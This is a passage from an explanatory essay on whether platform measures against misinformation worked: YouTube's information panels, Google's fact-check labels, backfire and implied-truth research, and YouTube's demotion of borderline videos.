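YouTube would not disclose which topics it had chosen. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Is Now Fact-Checking Videos About Climate Change* found seven of them in a mid-July post to Wikipedia's administrators. Global warming and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were the two that concerned contested science. The others included a UFO incident, a 1980 air crash and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. YouTube had been adding the climate panels since the launch on 9 July, without notifying the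 videos' uploaders, but the press noticed them only in August.

YouTube used an algorithm to choose which videos got a panel. At first only people in the United States could see the panels, and YouTube introduced them gradually, so two people could open the same video and only one would see the panel. When BuzzFeed News checked dozens of climate videos, the panel appeared more consistently on those with "global warming" or "climate change" in the title. A series of misleading climate videos from RT, a Russian news channel, had no climate panel, though it had one about RT's funding by the Russian government.

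The climate panel read "multiple lines of scientific evidence show that the climate system is warming". This is correct but misses much of the dispute, because a person can accept that the planet is warming and still deny that humans are the cause. Jason Reifler, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, thought YouTube could have chosen stronger wording, closer to what the two sides disagreed about. By 2023, YouTube was using United Nations text that named human activities as the main cause.

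### The same text under accurate and misleading videos

YouTube displayed a panel based on a video's subject, whatever the video claimed. This was much easier to automate, since the software only had to recognise the subject, not determine who was right. As a result, dozens of videos explaining the evidence for climate change carried the same panel as videos disputing it.

Joe Hanson, who makes science series for YouTube, was surprised to find the panel on "climate science videos" as well as conspiracy videos. The climate scientist Michael Mann compared it to a cigarette warning that a video "may or may not be promoting actual facts". But when Hanson polled viewers, the response was largely positive, and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist who found the panel on her own series, welcomed it. PragerU, which made some of the videos questioning climate change, was angrier than the educators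 and called the policy proof that YouTube was left-wing.

As Mann's joke suggests, a panel that appears under every video on a subject gives no information about whether a particular video is reliable, and viewers may draw their own conclusions. Hughes, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Viblio*, watched 12 people use YouTube and asked them how they decided what to trust. One had learned to ignore such boxes because YouTube also used pop-ups for advertisements, and realised only during the interview that this one led to the CDC's website. Another took the CDC panel under a video about COVID-19 vaccines as a sign of where the video got its information, which made the video "a little more trustworthy to me".

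If that viewer had been watching an anti-vaccination video, the panel would have given it the CDC's credibility. One case among 12 participants is too few to estimate how common the mistake is, and most of the participants were under 30. They also knew that the study was about misinformation, so they were probably paying more attention than usual. Even so, at most three of them mentioned information panels when deciding whether to trust a video, while at least four mentioned each of 15 other signals. All 12 mentioned the name of the channel, whether they had heard of it, and how professional the video looked.

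Hughes and colleagues then built a browser extension with a different kind of panel, which let users attach a source to a particular stretch of a video and label the source as supporting the claim, refuting it or explaining it further. The 12 people who tried it over about 15 days found it useful, although some worried that bad actors would misuse it. The labels address the CDC misunderstanding because a viewer can see whether the source agrees with the video. But somebody has to watch the video and judge the claim, which YouTube's panels don't require.

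### Vaccine videos after February 2019

The best evidence that panels changed anything comes from vaccine videos. Until early 2019, YouTube put a vaccine panel only on videos that mentioned MMR. The panel explained what the vaccine was for, which was little use to someone who had just heard a parent blame it for an injury. On 22 February 2019, BuzzFeed News reported that considerably more anti-vaccination videos now had a panel linking to Wikipedia's article on "vaccine hesitancy". The panel's text described vaccine hesitancy as one of the WHO's top ten threats to global health that year.

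In *The Effects of an Informational Intervention on Attention to Anti-Vaccination Content*, Kim, Yalcin and colleagues (2020) treated the change as a natural experiment, since researchers hadn't arranged it and it affected some videos but not similar ones. They tracked views of the videos that received the new panel and of matched videos that did not. Traffic to the videos with panels fell, both overall and relative to the matched videos.

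The comparison rules out explanations that apply equally to both groups, such as the public losing interest in the measles outbreak. It can't rule out other events that mainly affected the videos with panels, and there were two obvious candidates in February 2019.

The first is advertising. On the day the new panel was reported, YouTube said it would stop channels that promoted anti-vaccination content from running ads. Larry Cook, whose videos had come up repeatedly in BuzzFeed's tests, lost advertising on an entire channel. In its review of earlier research, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes the videos that Kim and colleagues studied as having lost advertising or gained the panel, and attributes the fall in traffic to both measures. Losing advertising could reduce traffic because uploaders have less reason to promote a channel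 that no longer earns them money.

The other possible explanation is YouTube's decision, announced a few weeks earlier, to recommend borderline videos less. The timing is suggestive, because BuzzFeed News recorded a drop in anti-vaccination recommendations on 19 and 20 February, just before the new panel was reported. YouTube said the recommendation changes would be gradual, so they probably continued while Kim and colleagues were measuring traffic. If YouTube's software was identifying anti-vaccination videos for both the panels and the recommendation changes, many of the videos that gained a panel would also have lost recommendations, and the matched videos would have been less affected.

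A change in recommendations is also the simpler explanation for a fall in views. Viewers see the panel under a video only after they open it, so the panel can hardly put them off opening the video the first time. It might stop them from sharing the video, watching it again or choosing a similar one next, but those effects are less direct than removing the video from recommendations.

The study is therefore good evidence that YouTube's measures of early 2019 together reduced the audience for these videos, but weak evidence that the panel did. View counts also don't measure whether the people who still watched became better informed.

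### Which searches brought up a panel

Godinez and Mustafaraj measured how often panels appeared in YouTube searches for conspiracy theories. They asked 309 Americans on Mechanical Turk for three search phrases each, and removing duplicates and nonsense left 620. Between March and July 2023, their software searched YouTube for every phrase on 16 dates from 14 locations in the United States, without logging in. Of the 138,880 results pages, 16.63% had an information panel of any kind.

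That figure is hard to interpret on its own because it includes phrases such as "aliens", for which a panel might seem unnecessary. It also counts each phrase once, no matter how many people suggested it. "Illuminati" was suggested 19 times in the survey and brought up a panel, so the share of real searches that bring up a panel could be higher.

Godinez and Mustafaraj also looked separately at topics for which at least one of their phrases had brought up a YouTube context panel, meaning one with background text from a source such as Britannica. Even on these topics, which YouTube had already decided needed explaining, the panel appeared on only 33.6% of the pages where it could have been expected.

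The software seemed to depend on keywords. Searching for "jfk assassination" brought up Britannica's article on the killing of President Kennedy, while "government killed jfk" did not. "QAnon", the name of an American conspiracy theory, brought up a panel, but "origin of q" did not, which is understandable because a single letter is ambiguous. Keywords didn't fully explain the results, though, because some phrases with the right words got no panel, and 22 phrases got one only on some days or in some places. The chemtrails theory had panels by then, but they varied by date. Searching for "what are chem trails?" brought up a fact-check on nine of the 16 dates and background text on the other seven.

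Four of the ten most popular topics had no context panel: COVID-19, vaccines, elections and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few searches about specific COVID-19 claims did return a fact-check. For example, a search for nanobots in the vaccine returned an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. More general searches about vaccines returned no background text.

Coverage could also change quickly. When the researchers repeated the searches in late October and early November 2023, 130 phrases brought up a panel on a single day, up from an earlier maximum of 108. Most of the new ones were about 11 September, a topic for which YouTube had added a Britannica panel. The researchers suspect a connection with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, which many people compared with the 2001 attacks. If that guess is right, YouTube responded to the news by covering an old conspiracy theory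 while leaving out vaccines, one of the original reasons for the panels.

When a panel did appear, it often didn't mention that anything was in dispute. Of the 31 context panels that Godinez and Mustafaraj found, seven referred to conspiracy theories and only one used the word "disproven". They suggest that YouTube might be avoiding publicity for theories that some users have never heard of, an approach known as "strategic silence". A plain account of the moon landing is enough for someone who searches for it out of curiosity, but it doesn't address the claims that someone has just heard in a video about faked photographs.

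### Panels under misleading videos

YouTube put panels under videos as well as on search pages. In October 2023, Science Feedback's *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation* started with 3,547 videos that professional fact-checkers had found to contain misinformation. Of these, 2,607 were no longer available, some because YouTube had removed them or closed the account. Of the 940 that remained, 350 (37%) had a panel.

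Those 350 videos had only 15% of the views, so the average video without a panel had more than three times as many views as the average video with one. Panels may have reduced viewing, but other explanations fit equally well. For instance, the most popular videos may have been about subjects that had no panel, or may have gained most of their views before YouTube introduced one. Some people would also have watched the 350 videos before the panels were added, so the 15% is not the share of viewers who saw a panel.

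To find out why so many videos had no panel, an analyst checked 100 of them, all in English or French and each about a single subject. Twenty-six were about subjects covered by panels that Science Feedback had already found elsewhere. If those 100 were typical, YouTube's software put a panel on about seven in ten of the videos for which it had one, a much better rate than on search pages. The larger problem was that the panels covered only a few subjects, which left out the other 74 videos.

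Nearly all the panels that Science Feedback found were one of these three:

| Subject | What the viewer could read without clicking | Share of panels |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | "Learn about vaccine progress from the WHO" | 45% |
| COVID-19 | "Get the latest information from the WHO on coronavirus" | 40% |
| Climate change | A United Nations definition that names human activities as the main cause | 11% |

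The gap that Godinez and Mustafaraj found for COVID-19 and vaccines existed on search pages but not under videos, where panels on these topics were the most common. But the COVID-19 panels did little more than direct viewers to the WHO's website, whereas the climate panel gave them a relevant fact even if they didn't click on it.

Clicking might not have helped much either. YouTube used the same link for very different claims, so a viewer who clicked under a video about the "Great Reset", a conspiracy theory about a secret plan by world leaders, would land on the WHO's general coronavirus page. Science Feedback expected viewers to treat the panels as "background noise", especially since the same panels appeared under reliable videos.

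### Four billion displays and no clicks

YouTube could settle part of this argument by publishing how often people click on the panels. In 2018 it told BuzzFeed News that it would measure the panels' effectiveness by clicks on the climate text, and Axios' *YouTube uses Wikipedia partnership to combat climate hoaxes* also listed clicks as one of the measures. The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of commitments that YouTube had signed, called for the same figure. For the first half of 2023, YouTube reported over 4 billion impressions in the EU, or about nine per inhabitant, but an impression means only that the panel was displayed. According to Science Feedback, YouTube had not provided a click-through rate as of October 2023.

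A click-through rate would be an imperfect measure, because people can read a two-line definition without clicking. But clicking was the only way to learn anything from the COVID-19 panels, so a very low rate would mean that these panels, the most common kind, had informed almost nobody. The missing click-through rate is harder to excuse because YouTube presented panels to the EU as its only mechanism for directing users to authoritative sources under that part of the code.

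Little independent research has measured the panels' effect on viewers. Science Feedback looked for academic articles mainly about the panels and found none, although it missed the work of Kim and colleagues, probably because they called the panel an "informational intervention". A year later, Godinez and Mustafaraj still listed the panels' effect on what people watch and believe as a subject for future work. It is hard to find a published experiment in which people watched the same misleading video with or without one of YouTube's topic panels and then answered questions about the subject.

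The closest available evidence is an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues, in which a plainly worded box beside search results informed people better than one that was harder to understand. This gives some reason to think a short, clear text can help. But the participants had been asked to look for information about vaccination, while many people on YouTube are there to be entertained and have a video playing just above the panel.

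### The panels in 2025 and 2026

YouTube kept its panels after the pandemic but did not show them to everyone. *Youtube's safety* (Jurg, Romano and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research group AI Forensics, tested 16 panels and labels in all 83 languages that YouTube supports. Twelve were topic panels, on subjects such as climate change, chemtrails and the flat earth, and four were labels describing who had published a video. Only English had all 16. Spanish, French and German had all but a new label for fact-checking organisations, while many African and Southeast Asian languages had few. Availability usually depended on the language a person had chosen in the settings, not the country they were in, so someone in the Netherlands could lose a panel by using YouTube in Dutch.

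As with autocomplete during the pandemic, people who used YouTube in English got the most protection, whether or not misinformation was worse in other languages.

The topics also changed between January and April 2025. The COVID-19 banner disappeared from the top of most of the search pages that Jurg and colleagues tested, although a box from the WHO remained a few videos further down. The climate panel spread to more languages, including Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. Only the labels identifying a channel as a licensed doctor or a national health authority were available in every language. These labels avoid the confusion over the CDC panel because they describe the people who made the video and appear only when the description is true.

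In March 2026, YouTube's help page *Topical context in information panel* still stated that panels appear regardless of the views in a video. It no longer included a sentence from the June 2024 version saying that YouTube was working to bring panels to more countries and regions. It did mention that viewers can dismiss a panel and never see it again for that topic. This option is reasonable for somebody like Hanson or Hayhoe, who must have seen the climate text hundreds of times, but it is also available to anyone who finds the text irritating because they think climate change is a hoax.

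## Did fact-check labels work, or did they strengthen false beliefs?

Fact-check labels gave a verdict on a specific claim, whereas YouTube's panels described a subject and left viewers to judge whether the video was right. Google introduced a fact-check label in Search and News in 2016 (Anderson, 2017, *Making it easier for publishers to share fact check content*). The label came to rely on ClaimReview, a short piece of code that fact-checkers add to their articles to identify the claim they checked and their verdict. When one of these articles came up in a search, Google displayed the claim and the verdict with the link. After the 2016 US election, Facebook introduced a label that appeared on the false story itself and read "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

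Labels like these could do harm in two ways. Readers who resent a correction might believe the false claim more firmly, which researchers call a backfire effect. Readers who see warnings on some false stories might assume that stories without warnings are true, which is called the implied truth effect. The backfire effect is much more famous, but the evidence for the implied truth effect is better.

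### The backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) is the best-known evidence that corrections backfire. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. The following spring, another 197 students took part in further experiments, including one on Bush's claim that tax cuts had increased government revenue. The table gives the share of students who agreed with the false claim.

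| Claim | Students | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

The 2005 experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the large percentage jump reflects about five people's answers. The wording of the question may also have contributed. Students rated a statement that Saddam Hussein had the weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A conservative could accept that nobody had found any weapons and take that as a reason to agree.

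When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with a simpler question, the result reversed, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The researchers thought the new wording might explain this, or that conservatives had come to care less about the war. In another experiment, they corrected the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, since he had only limited federal funding for it. That correction persuaded conservatives and centrists and had no reliable effect on liberals, but it didn't backfire.

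In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired. They told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute that runs a network of fact-checkers, that people were still especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other political side.

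Nyhan has largely accepted this. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls such effects "extremely rare in practice" and complains that journalists and other researchers read far too much into the 2010 results. Most of this research concerns American politics, but he also cites evidence that people who learn of the scientific consensus on climate change become more likely to accept that humans are causing it.

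Nyhan argues that false beliefs persist, even if corrections usually work, because corrections wear off, politicians keep repeating the false claims, and the people who most need a correction never see it. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. If he is right, putting a warning on the false story itself makes sense, because everyone who sees the story can see the warning.

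### The implied truth effect

No company can check everything, so a system of warnings always leaves some false stories unmarked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, worked out what a rational reader should make of a headline with no warning. In a simplified version of their model, fact-checkers never make mistakes, they check a fraction *c* of headlines, and the reader starts out thinking that a fraction *p* of headlines are true. The chance that an unmarked headline is true is then

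*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Suppose half of all headlines are true. If fact-checkers have examined three-quarters of them and marked the false ones, an unmarked headline has an 80% chance of being true. If they have examined only 5%, the chance is 51%, barely above the original 50%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how much checking readers think is happening.

A 2017 experiment tested Facebook's "disputed" tag on 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, and one group saw the tag on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings of untagged headlines rose, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Both the drop and the rise were tiny, perhaps because many people never noticed the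 tag. Of those asked what the lack of a tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The tag did not backfire here either. It worked about twice as well on false headlines that suited the reader's politics as on those that didn't.

In a second experiment, in 2019, the researchers made the warning obvious by stamping "FALSE" in red across the picture, then asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing.

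| Headline | Would share |
|---|---|
| False, shown to people who saw no stamps | 29.8% |
| False, stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| False, unstamped among stamped ones | 36.2% |
| True, shown to people who saw no stamps | 40.9% |
| True, unstamped among stamped ones | 44.5% |

The stamps did more good than harm in this experiment because they covered 12 of the 16 false headlines that each person saw. If they had covered fewer than about a third, the extra sharing of unstamped false headlines would have outweighed the reduced sharing of stamped ones. This calculation assumes that people would have trusted unstamped headlines just as much with fewer stamps, but the researchers had told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, the same 80% as in the formula, so people who trusted them more were reasoning correctly. Fact-checkers on a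 real platform probably get to far less than a third of false headlines, and the danger is that users overestimate how much has been checked.

A third group also saw "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, so they could tell that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, while the "FALSE" stamps worked as well as before. This seems a good remedy, though fact-checkers would have to spend time on stories that nobody doubts.

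In December 2017, Facebook replaced its "disputed" tag, which gave only a verdict, with links to related articles that offered an explanation. Fact-checkers needed help reaching people. According to a BuzzFeed News analysis reported by Poynter (2018), fact-checks of that year's most popular hoaxes got 0.5% as much engagement on Facebook as the hoaxes did.

### Short comments and full corrections

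Users also correct each other. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw four of the false posts with a short correcting comment from another user, and others saw the same comments with a link to a fact-check from an organisation such as the BBC or Reuters.

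The comments lowered belief in the false posts by 1% to 11%, depending on the country and whether the comment included a link. Only the largest reduction, for comments with links in India, was statistically significant. Adding a link made no reliable difference overall, although participants saw only a preview and couldn't click on it. British participants hardly believed the posts to begin with, so there was little false belief to correct.

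The false posts without a comment gained no credibility. This fits the model behind the implied truth effect well enough, even though the effect itself didn't appear. Nobody expects other Facebook users to check every post, whereas a company's official warning suggests that it has a system for checking them.

Fuller corrections did better. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, recruited 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each read one misleading article, which claimed, for example, that the planet hasn't warmed since 1998 or that the COVID-19 vaccine doesn't work. Some first read a warning about common misleading techniques (a "prebunk"), some read a refutation afterward (a "debunk"), and the rest read only the article. Half of the warnings and refutations named the European Commission as their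 source, and half named no source.

Every version made people less likely to agree with the false claim, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. They also reduced the share who would pass the article on approvingly:

| Correction | Change in willingness to share in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Refutation afterwards, no source | −9.2 |
| Refutation afterwards, European Commission | −7.1 |
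| Warning beforehand, no source | −5.8 |
| Warning beforehand, European Commission | −4.4 |

The refutations worked slightly better than the warnings, which is convenient for platforms, since they can refute a claim only after somebody has made it. But warnings don't require anyone to check the particular article.

Naming the Commission made no significant difference overall. Among people with little trust in the European Union, however, the Commission's refutation reduced the article's credibility less than the anonymous one did. It did not backfire, but these may be the people who are hardest to persuade anyway. The finding is tentative because the researchers asked about trust only after the corrections, which might have affected it. Four of the eight researchers also worked for the Commission, so they were testing their own employer's credibility. And since participants answered straight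 after reading, the experiment can't show whether the corrections' effect lasted any longer than that of Obama's birth certificate.

### Google's "reviewed claims"

Google's worst failure with fact-checks involved its knowledge panels about news publishers and had little to do with how readers think. In November 2017, the company began using these panels to show the topics publishers covered, the awards they had won, and claims of theirs that fact-checkers had reviewed (Zhou, 2017, *Learn more about publishers on Google*). People who searched for certain publishers by name could click on a "Reviewed claims" tab to see a list of fact-checks. Publishers couldn't opt out, according to Google's *Learn about a news publisher*.

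On 9 January 2018, the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, complained that Google had attached the wrong fact-check to one of its articles. The article reported that Robert Mueller, who was investigating Donald Trump's links with Russia, had hired a donor to Hillary Clinton. Google had matched it with a Washington Post fact-check of a claim the article didn't make, that everyone on Mueller's team supported Clinton. The Post said its fact-check had never mentioned the Daily Caller and that it couldn't explain why Google had connected the two. Google admitted the mistake to Poynter (2018) and blamed bugs in its algorithm. On 19 January it suspended the fact-check feature, telling Poynter (2018) that it was "unable to deliver the quality we'd like for users".

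The error was not rare. In *'Highly Partisan' and 'Blatantly Wrong'*, Lurie and Mustafaraj (2020) had recorded the tabs that same month while auditing searches for 1,150 partisan or unreliable American sites. They found 59 publishers with a tab and 221 fact-checks in total. In 128 of these (58%), the fact-checker had neither named the publisher nor linked to it. They concluded that Google was using claim matching, in which software compares the text of articles with existing fact-checks and pairs those that seem to concern the same claim. Google's public description of the feature didn't mention this.

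A match of this kind can be valid, because false claims spread from site to site and no fact-checker can list everyone who repeats them. But it is hard to say what should count as a match. When The Federalist, another conservative site, mentioned an old allegation against Bill Clinton in one sentence, Google attached a fact-check of a different claim, that Oxford had expelled him over it. The Daily Caller's case is less clear than it first appears, because the Post had also examined whether lawyers who donated to Democrats could investigate Trump fairly, and the Daily Caller's article quoted a politician questioning exactly that.

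Google also used an odd rule to decide which publishers got the tab. It compared the number of fact-checks a publisher had attracted with the number of articles it published, and ignored the verdicts. A publisher could in principle get the tab even if fact-checkers kept finding it accurate, though few people who saw "Reviewed claims" on one site and a list of awards on another would have guessed that. Infowars, notorious for conspiracy theories, had no tab.

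Lurie and Mustafaraj collected 45 articles about the feature, nearly all of which accused Google of bias against conservatives. By their classification, 31 of the 59 publishers were on the right, 14 were on the left, and 14 published conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or fake news, including the health site Natural News. They found no evidence that Google had targeted conservatives, and several large conservative publications, such as National Review, had no tab. An uneven count wouldn't prove bias, since some kinds of publisher may attract more fact-checks than others. But Google wouldn't explain how it chose the publishers, so critics could still assume it was biased.

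Google's mistakes also hurt fact-checkers. The company told publishers they could take complaints to whoever wrote the fact-check, even though the fact-checker might have had no part in matching it to the publisher. Some publishers then attacked fact-checkers such as Climate Feedback, which reviews claims about climate change, as partisan. Google withdrew the tab before anyone had tested whether it informed or misled readers, and many people may never have noticed it.

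### The end of the label in Google Search

The ordinary label on fact-checkers' own articles lasted until 2025. On 12 June that year, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview information in search results, along with six other special formats. It said the formats were "not commonly used in Search" and no longer gave users much additional value. The change didn't affect rankings, and fact-checks could still appear in the results as links without the verdict.

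Google removed the labels without warning fact-checkers, according to *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity pointed out that people in the European Union had seen the labels more than 120 million times in six months of 2024. Poynter (2025) reports that Google called the removal a "minor cleanup" affecting a very small percentage of results. Both descriptions can be true, because the EU figure is about one view for every four inhabitants in half a year, a small fraction of the rate for YouTube's panels.

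Google also said its tests showed no effect on traffic to fact-checkers' pages, but traffic figures don't count people who used to read the verdict without clicking. Google doesn't seem to have published any test of whether seeing the label made people's beliefs more accurate.

Google also didn't argue that the labels had strengthened false beliefs. Full Fact said it didn't know why Google had acted, but suspected competition over AI and pressure from the US administration to weaken moderation. Full Fact had an interest in the matter because it had received money from Google's charitable arm since 2019, and Poynter has also had Google funding. The timing fits a wider retreat from fact-checking. In January 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The same month, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told the European Commission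 that the company would leave the fact-checking commitments in the EU's disinformation code before they became part of EU law. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Walker wrote that building fact-checks into Search and YouTube "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services".

Anyone can still use the ClaimReview code, and some fact-checkers now use it to supply chatbots with their findings. Google has turned to measuring its own performance by the factual accuracy of its AI-written search answers, which it called "an objective indicator" in figures on misinformation for a UK parliamentary committee in 2026.

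## Did recommending fewer misleading videos reduce what people saw?

Panels and fact-check labels can help only people who have already come across a false claim. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would also recommend some misleading videos less, to try to keep them from finding an audience. Recommendations drive more viewing on YouTube than searches or subscriptions do, so this change could in principle achieve more than any panel.

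The change applied to borderline content and to videos that "could misinform users in harmful ways". YouTube's examples were flat-earth videos, videos selling bogus cures for grave diseases, and videos that told obvious falsehoods about events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. The videos stayed online and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

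### How YouTube chose the videos

According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, YouTube relied on outside evaluators, who train on the same public guidelines as Google's quality raters. The evaluators have no part in removing videos, which separate reviewers handle.

YouTube used the evaluators' opinions more directly than Google said it used its raters' scores. Evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. Up to nine people assess each video, and doctors advise on videos about specific treatments. YouTube combines the answers into a score, then trains software to imitate the evaluators' decisions. The software assesses videos across the whole site, so it can demote videos that no evaluator has watched.

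Demoting a video overrides the usual signs that viewers like it. YouTube acknowledged in 2021 that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the earth is flat, but said it still didn't want to recommend them. One reason it gave for not deleting such videos was that misinformation "often lacks a clear consensus". That is a good argument for caution on open questions, but it hardly applies to flat-earth videos.

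### The 50% and 70% figures

YouTube's June 2019 post *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* now says that "watch time" of misleading videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. When Benton (2019) quoted the post for Harvard's Nieman Foundation on the day it was published, the figure was for the "number of views". The two measures can differ a good deal, since a person who clicks on a video and leaves after ten seconds adds a view but almost no watch time.

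In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* raised the figure to 70%, after more than 30 further changes. According to a footnote, it compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January. The figure covers only American viewers who reached a video through a recommendation and did not subscribe to the channel, so it leaves out views from subscribers, searches and links from other sites.

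Press coverage left out some of these limits. A Washington Post report, which the South China Morning Post ran as *What's happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube?*, described a 70% cut in the average time US viewers spent watching borderline videos. That would be a much larger reduction than YouTube's figure, which covered only viewing that came from recommendations to non-subscribers. If those recommendations had accounted for half of all borderline viewing in January, a 70% fall in that half would have reduced the total by 35%, if nothing else changed. If they had accounted for a fifth, the total would have fallen by 14%. YouTube didn't publish the share, or the number of hours before and after.

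YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline. If its software failed to flag a misleading video, YouTube would keep recommending it and might also leave it out of the statistics.

Some evidence from outside YouTube suggested a real change. Views of flat-earth promoter Mark Sargent's YouTube videos dropped sharply, according to WIRED's *YouTube’s Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, and fans of conspiracy videos complained that they now found only debunking videos. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the change to every country where it operates. Its goal was to keep views of borderline content that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. YouTube had already put all viewing of such content in the United States at "a fraction of 1%", so the goal may not have required any further reduction there.

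### Eight million recommendations

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube’s promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked YouTube's claims independently. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended next. It used American internet addresses and no account or cookies, so YouTube had no viewing history to draw on. The researchers kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, collecting more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months.

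To find the conspiracy videos among them, the researchers trained a classifier, software that estimates how likely a video is to promote a conspiracy theory. It used the transcript, the title and description, and up to 200 comments. The comments contributed most to the estimate, and the word "they" was a strong clue. In a test on 340 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial (its precision), and it found 86% of the conspiratorial ones (its recall).

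The researchers allowed for false alarms by weighting each flagged video by its probability of being conspiratorial, so a video with a 70% probability counted as 0.7 of a conspiratorial video. They did not correct for videos the classifier missed, so their totals are probably too low.

By this count, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. The fall broadly supports YouTube's claims, although the count measures recommendations rather than watch time, and some of the fall may have been the end of an unusual boom.

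Faddoul and colleagues then weighted each recommendation by the number of views of the video it appeared beside. This measure peaked at about 6% and reached its low in May 2019. It then rose, and by early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of YouTube's announcement.

The two measures can differ. In a hypothetical example, YouTube has only two source videos, one with 10,000 views and one with 90,000, and shows 20 recommendations beside each.

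| Time | Conspiracy videos beside the small video | Conspiracy videos beside the large video | Unweighted share | Share weighted by views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3 | 1 | 10% | 6% |
| Low point | 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Later | 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 4.5% |

In the last row, one recommendation in 40 (2.5%) is a conspiracy video. But the large video gets 90% of the views, and one in 20 of its recommendations is a conspiracy video, so the weighted share is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. The unweighted share is the same at the low point and the later date, but by the later date nine times as many views come with a conspiracy video recommended alongside. The weighted measure is therefore closer to what people saw, though it doesn't show whether they clicked.

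Something similar happened on the real site. Ten channels, including that of David Icke, who claims that reptilians live among us, supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. The share from five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that YouTube had put such channels on a list of trusted sources, and YouTube did name Fox News among the "authoritative voices" it promoted. If the researchers are right, YouTube repeated a weakness of Google's ranking changes, which seem to have depended more on the publisher than on the individual page.

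The classifier may also have exaggerated the rebound. Other researchers who later used its list of videos found 28 from mainstream news organisations, and judged that most were probably mistakes. One of the 28 was an interview titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". UFOs were in the news for legitimate reasons, and one of the five rising channels was devoted to a US Navy sighting.

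### Vaccines, climate and the pyramids

The results varied greatly by subject. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or 11 September, the three examples in YouTube's announcement. They credited YouTube with effectively filtering out claims that vaccines cause autism. They found no conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus among the recommendations in early 2020, although many were on the site.

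YouTube still often recommended videos that called climate change a hoax or promoted theories that governments were secretly engineering the climate, such as chemtrails. These videos belonged to a broad category of alternative science and history, which also included claims about aliens and the pyramids and made up 52% of all conspiracy recommendations. Religious prophecies made up another 19%, and political theories such as QAnon 13%.

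Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube had the technology to demote whatever it chose, and that the gaps in what it demoted reflected its policy. The pattern fits, since the subjects that disappeared were the ones that had embarrassed YouTube in the press. Expert consensus can't explain why YouTube treated climate change and the MMR vaccine differently, because the human causes of climate change are as settled as the vaccine's safety. Possible harm might explain it, because a parent who doubts a vaccine can refuse it the same day, while doubting global warming does less immediate damage.

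Matamoros-Fernandez, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *WHAT’S ‘UP NEXT’?*, also found that the effect depended on the subject. They followed chains of recommendations from a set of searches and saw that YouTube boosted established media outlets but still recommended some misleading videos.

### Links on Twitter and Reddit

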